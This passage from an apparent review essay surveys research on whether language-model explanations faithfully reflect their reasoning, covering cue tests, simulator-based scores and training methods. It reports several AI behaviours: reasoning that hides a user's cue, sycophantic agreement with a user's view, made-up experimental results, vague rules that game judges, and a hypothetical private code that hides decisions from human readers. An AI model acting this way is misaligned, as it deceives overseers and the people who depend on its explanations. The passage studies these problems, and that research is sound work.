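Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate a planted cue with the question of whether 3! (3 × 2 × 1) equals 3 or 6. A model that normally answers 6 might switch to 3 if the user suggests it, and write "3! = 3" as its reasoning without mentioning the user. Someone who believed this reasoning would expect the model to answer 3 even without the suggestion. A cue test is thus close to counterfactual simulation, but researchers check whether the explanation mentions the cue rather than what a reader would predict from it.

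The weakness of the altered chain of thought may become more important. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Parcalabescu and Frank also object to the whole approach because all these tests compare some of a model's outputs with others, so they measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, because a model could produce its answers and explanations by separate processes that happen to agree. When they ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely from test to test, which is hard to explain if the tests all measure the same quality.

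Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. If the loan model's answer depended mostly on late payments and its explanation mostly on income, the score would be low. They call this a small step towards measuring faithfulness but classify it as a test of self-consistency.

The objection applies equally to simulation gain, which compares an explanation with the model's later answers. Consistency between the two is enough for someone who only wants to predict the model, but not for the regulator, since a model could consistently cite income while rejecting the same people because of their postcode.

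Madsen and colleagues use self-consistency checks to measure faithfulness directly. In one example, Llama 2 decides that a candidate with a biology degree is a poor fit for a software job. The researchers ask the model to edit the résumé so that it would say yes, and it changes the degree to computer science. They submit the edited résumé in a new conversation, and the edit counts as a faithful explanation if the model says yes. The largest version of Llama 2 passed consistently when it edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment, but not on the other three tasks.

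This check uses no readers, so their world knowledge can't affect the result. But it still tests prediction, because when the model edits the résumé, it predicts its own answer to the new version. A model that had learned only how recruiters usually think might also pass, since most recruiters would prefer the computer science degree. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be self-consistent without any knowledge of itself if it imitated people well enough in both tasks.

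*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts the check to free-text explanations. Researchers edit the explanation so that it supports a different answer and give it to the model along with the original question. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. A model that follows whatever text it receives would do very well on this test. The paper also uses a second score and counts the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful, however good or bad they are. We learn little from either result about why the model gave its original answer.

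### When cues stop working

Mayne and colleagues argue that cue tests become less informative as models improve. A cue test can reveal an unfaithful explanation only when the cue changes the answer, and better models follow fewer cues. Suppose researchers add a misleading suggestion to 1,000 questions. An older model changes its answer on 300 of them and mentions the suggestion in 90 of those cases, or 30%, so the true rate is plausibly between about 25% and 35%. A newer model changes its answer on only 10 questions and mentions the suggestion in 3 of those cases. That is also 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. If a model never follows the suggestion, the test produces no cases to score.

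Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem and make the same argument about tests that look for errors in a model's reasoning. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company stated that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for faithful reasoning. Their alternative is to change details that ought to matter, such as a patient's type of chest pain, because a model should still respond to those however capable it becomes.

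The argument holds for a fixed set of cues, but researchers can look for subtler cues or ask harder questions, where a model may be less sure of its answer. Simulation gain can also become less informative when a simulator already predicts a model well, because explanations can't improve its predictions much.

Cue tests also have an advantage over an average gain, because the researchers know one thing that influenced the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it. An explanation can improve most predictions and still leave out the one influence somebody asks about. To answer the regulator's question, the bank could resubmit past applications with only the postcode changed, find those where the decision changes, and count how many of their explanations mention postcode.

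## Training models to give explanations that predict their behaviour

Most simulation tests grade existing explanations. The bank could also use such a test to train its loan model to write the explanations that most help a simulator predict its decisions. Ideally, the model would learn to describe its reasons more accurately. But it could score just as well by stating its decision in every explanation, or by changing its decisions to match a crude explanation, for example by rejecting everyone who has ever paid late.

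### A game between two models

Hase and colleagues tried such training in 2020, in the study that introduced leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). They had two models learn together. The first answered questions and explained its answers, while the second, the simulator, learned to predict the first model's answers. The first model also had to minimise this loss, averaged over all items:

loss = −[α log P(output | input and explanation) − (1 − α) log P(output | explanation alone)]

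The probabilities come from the simulator. The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator predict the output when it also has the input, and the second penalises explanations that let it predict the output without the input. The weight α was 0.8 for the commonsense questions in CoS-E and 0.9 for the sentence pairs in e-SNLI.

Suppose α is 0.8 and the loan model has rejected an applicant. If its explanation is just "reject", the simulator is certain of the output with or without the application, so the loss is 0. With a more informative explanation, the simulator might be 50% confident of the output from the explanation alone and 95% confident when it also sees the application, which gives a better loss of about −0.10. But if seeing both made the simulator only 80% confident, the loss would be 0.04 and the model would do better to write "reject", so the penalty discourages leakage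 but doesn't rule it out.

Text consists of separate words, so the researchers could only approximate how a small change in the first model would affect the simulator. With their more stable method, leakage on CoS-E fell from 85.6% to 75.2% for the model that wrote explanations to fit its answers. Its LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, but that increase is within the margin of error.

Only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1 on e-SNLI for the model that wrote explanations without access to its answers. Even this rise is doubtful, because the same kind of model's score had varied by more between training runs without the game. The paper's other method, reinforcement learning, was unstable and in one case lowered LAS from −1.3 to −9.2.

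### Changing the answers to fit the explanation

A model might say that sparrows can fly because all birds can, and then deny that penguins can fly. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to avoid such contradictions. Chen also led the 2023 study in which GPT-4's explanation about pork in Casablanca misled readers.

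In this method, GPT-4 takes a question and an explanation and writes follow-up questions that the explanation should answer. Claude 2 answers them in line with the explanation, and the explained model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, then trains on the results. In the bird example, it would learn to answer that penguins can fly, which is false but consistent with the explanation that all birds can. Even so, the model's average accuracy rose by two to three points after training, though it fell on three of the seven datasets the model hadn't trained on.

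Precision, the share of follow-up answers that matched a simulator's expectations, rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training and from 76.1% to 79.4% on the other seven. As in the 2023 study, there was no baseline without explanations. When Llama 2 wrote its own training examples for one dataset, precision rose by a relative 4.4%, but the model's accuracy on the questions fell by 5.4%.

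In one example, the question is whether the film *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*. The model's explanation gave the same release dates before and after training, but precision for this question rose from 6% to 95% because the model's answers to the follow-up questions changed. Someone who just wants a predictable model may be happy with a change in either the explanations or the answers. But training the bank's model to decide differently won't help a regulator who wants to know how the current model makes decisions.

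In *Self-CTRL*, a language model states a rule for how it handles a category of request, and separately responds to actual requests in that category. Other copies of the model judge whether the responses fit the rule. The researchers can then train the model to state rules that match its responses, to give responses that match its rules, or to do both at once.

Training the rules raised the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) from −0.09 to 0.81, so a simulator that read the new rules made 81% fewer mistakes in predicting refusals than one that didn't. Training the responses cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5% but lowered NSG to −0.29. Training both gave an NSG of 0.66 and a success rate of 3.5% for harmful requests.

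Training meant to change only a model's explanations can also change its other behaviour, so the training examples may no longer describe the model accurately. *Introspective Coupling* trained a model to say whether its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed, using examples based on its original behaviour. The training also penalised the model for departing from that behaviour, but it still changed slightly. Where the original and new behaviour called for different descriptions, the model described the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task. Without the penalty, its behaviour changed more, and its descriptions fitted the original model better than the current one.

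### Counterfactual simulation training, step by step

Hase returned to training with a simulator six years after the two-model game. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write chains of thought from which a simulator could predict their answers to other questions. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The researchers pair each question with a second one. In one setting, the original question contains a cue that favours some answer, such as the user's opinion, and the second question is identical except that the cue is missing. In the other setting, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least instead of the most.
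2. The explained model answers both questions, writing a chain of thought before each answer. For related questions, it answers the original 16 times to provide a choice of reasoning.
3. The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the second question. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning, which shows whether the reasoning helped.
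4. If the simulator was wrong despite having the reasoning, an untrained copy of the explained model rewrites the reasoning. It gets ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. The explained model trains to imitate the reasoning that worked and to avoid the reasoning that failed.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss in the last step is

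loss = −*R* log P(good reasoning and its answer) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − P(bad reasoning and its answer))

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the good reasoning, and the second falls as the model becomes less likely to write the bad reasoning. Hase and Potts set the weight *R* to 5 for reasoning that changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

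The model may still follow cues, as long as its reasoning makes this clear. In one test question, a woman ate the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and the user sees nothing wrong with it. After training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally call this unacceptable. It then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that the act was fine. A simulator can easily tell from this what the model would say if the user hadn't given an opinion.

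The training can nevertheless affect how often the model follows cues. A simulator without the reasoning rarely suspects that a cue changed an answer, so the reasoning corrects its prediction mostly when a cue did change the answer. A large *R* therefore encourages the model to follow cues as well as to report them. Hase and Potts chose *R* = 5 because, in sufficiently large models, this kept the rate of following cues roughly constant.

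### Thirty-five points with a cue and two without

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the cues used in training changed gpt-oss-120b's answer 35% of the time. A simulator that never suspected a cue would therefore be right about 65% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Hase and Potts scored the cue experiments with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator correctly attributes to the cue, and the false alarm rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. The simulator that never attributes an answer to the cue has a recall of 0 and so a G-mean of 0. One that identifies 80% of the cue-driven answers and raises false alarms on 10% of the others has a G-mean of √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.85.

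Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by about 35 points on MMLU and by at least 31 points on each of four other datasets. On SNLI, the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs, recall rose from 12% to 87% with a false alarm rate below 3%. The simulator's score without the reasoning hardly changed, so the improvement came from the model's reasoning, not from changes in its answers.

With related questions instead of cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The two figures aren't on the same scale, since a simulator can be 65% accurate with a G-mean of 0, but the effect on related questions was still small. On SNLI, the simulation gain from reading the reasoning rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on a set of questions about justice it rose from 1.5 to 3. On two other datasets, predictions made without the reasoning also improved, so the model's answers themselves had become easier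 to predict. On MMLU there was no improvement.

The cue test is easier partly because the model's reasoning can contain the answer that the simulator has to predict. In the donut example, the model wrote down what it would have said without the user's opinion. It can't do this for a related question that it hasn't seen. Hase and Potts tried a harder version of the cue test in which only the second question contained a cue. The model then had to describe in advance how it would respond, and it guessed which cue to discuss.

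Instructions were less effective than training. The best prompt told Qwen3-235B that a simulator would use its reasoning to predict its answer to a changed question. This raised the G-mean by about 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Asking gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer made little difference.

Rewriting the reasoning also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, where the model had to find good reasoning by trial and error. With rewriting, the G-mean reached 78% in two hours, compared with more than ten hours for reinforcement learning alone. On kinds of cue that the models hadn't seen in training, the score was 81% with rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning alone.

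Training improved the reasoning of the largest Qwen3 model tested more than that of the smallest. Before training, both had a G-mean of 35% on unfamiliar cues, a measure of how informative their reasoning was. Training raised it to 61% for the smallest, which has 4 billion parameters, and to 70% for the largest. The largest did not clearly outperform a model with 30 billion parameters, so the advantage of size may level off.

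The method largely failed when a cue argued against an answer, for example by marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, but from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. The model had trained on cues against an answer and fitted the training examples perfectly, but it didn't generalise to new questions. Hase and Potts suspect that the negative wording caused this, because earlier research found that language models handle negation badly. They also saw no transfer between the cue setting and the related questions, and trained separate models for the two.

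### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations on behaviour that arose in ordinary use. An investigator model looked for unexpected responses to real prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, while explaining a short program, Gemma 3 27B wrote that one function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", although "max" isn't the upper limit of the range. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

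Each investigation produced a written explanation and the measured effects of several edits. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to write explanations like the investigators'. They gave a simulator a new conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. An edit counted as a change if it made the behaviour at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as no change if its effect was 15 points or less. They excluded edits with effects in between.

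The five simulators ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The untrained models' explanations didn't improve any simulator's predictions. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. These explanations named specific causes with great confidence and were often wrong.

In a separate test, users stated an opinion about a moral dilemma before Qwen3-8B gave its verdict. After training, the model's explanations cited the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where it had changed the verdict and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. The model had learned to name a likely cause, but not to identify when that cause had affected the verdict.

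Karvonen and colleagues got better results by training the same two models to answer only yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both models then predicted this about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same conversations. The ability also carried over to planted cues, which hadn't been part of the training.

The difficulty therefore seems to lie in writing the explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. The researchers trained models to say whether a phrase inserted into a question had changed their answer, and the correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from near zero to more than 0.66. But when asked to explain their answers, the same models still tended not to mention phrases they had correctly identified as influential.

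### Why the results differ

Mayne and colleagues had found that untrained models' explanations improved predictions for all 18 models they tested. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. A patient description contains a limited number of facts, and an explanation can identify which mattered most. A real conversation may contain dozens of possible causes, so an explanation can correctly identify one and still not help predict the effect of an edit that concerns another. The investigators had also chosen behaviour because it was unexpected, so a model's usual account of its behaviour was less likely to apply.

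The simulators' accuracy without an explanation also matters. A strong simulator could already predict many effects from the conversation alone, so a false explanation could make more of its correct predictions wrong. A weak simulator was closer to guessing, so it had fewer correct predictions to lose and could benefit from even a rough indication of the cause.

Counterfactual simulation training also uses a different reward. Hase and Potts kept only reasoning that had led a simulator to the right prediction. The models in the August study learned to imitate the investigators' reports, and nothing in the training checked whether their own explanations were useful. The reports contained experimental results, such as how often a mistake disappeared after an edit. A model that imitates them hasn't run any experiments, so it will probably make such results up.

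The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. When the prompt contains one planted cue, what the explanation must cover is known in advance, and training can teach the model to cover it. When the relevant cause could be anything in the prompt, neither method improved explanations much.

### Explanations fitted to one simulator

If training had rewarded the explanations in the August study for helping a weak simulator, it would have favoured some that misled a strong one. The weaknesses of a simulator used in training therefore influence what the model learns to write.

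The risk is greatest when the simulator learns alongside the explained model, as it did in the 2020 game, because the two could develop a private code. Suppose the loan model begins an explanation with "Overall" whenever its decision is the opposite of what the application would suggest. A simulator could learn this and predict every decision, while a loan officer wouldn't notice the pattern. The leakage penalty wouldn't prevent this, because no one can infer the decision from "Overall" without the application.

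Hase and colleagues didn't report such a code, but they warned that their training might increase "pragmatic drift", a widening gap between how well people and models interpret the same text. They trained a new, larger simulator before calculating the final scores, but this is only a partial safeguard because it learned from the same explanations and could have learned the same code.

Counterfactual simulation training keeps the simulator fixed, so the simulator can't learn a new code from the explained model. But the method makes ten attempts at each rewrite, so it can still select wording that happens to influence only this simulator's predictions. In the main experiments, the same simulator selected the training examples and scored the results, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement would remain with a different simulator.

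A model can also exploit a judge by giving vague explanations. In early versions of *Self-CTRL*, models often ended up giving "be safe" as their principle in every situation. A judge could find nearly any response consistent with this, but nobody could use it to predict which requests the model would refuse. The researchers therefore asked the models for specific conditions and used several judges with conflicting ethical outlooks, who would interpret a vague rule differently.

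In a further test, Gemini, which had not been a judge in training, wrote requests that the model should refuse under its own rules. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% after training on its rules, so the improvement was not limited to the original judges. When trained on its responses alone, it refused 62%, perhaps because its rules were still vague and Gemini interpreted them differently.

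Cheah and colleagues train models without a simulator. They argue that rewards from an outside judge can favour persuasive explanations over true ones. Instead, they insert a phrase into a question and reward the model for mentioning the phrase in its explanation if it changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it didn't. After this training, the correlation between a phrase's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation reached 0.66, and 0.69 on a dataset the model hadn't trained on. But models trained on inserted random words mostly failed to apply the skill to inserted user opinions, and vice versa. The reward also depends only on whether the phrase is mentioned, so a model could earn it by naming an influential phrase and claiming to have ignored it.

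These studies used language models or automatic checks to score the trained explanations, so it is still unknown whether the explanations would help people predict the models better. Before relying on such training, the bank could keep a simulator from another model family out of training and use it for the final test. It could also have some of its loan officers predict the model's decisions with the old and the new explanations.
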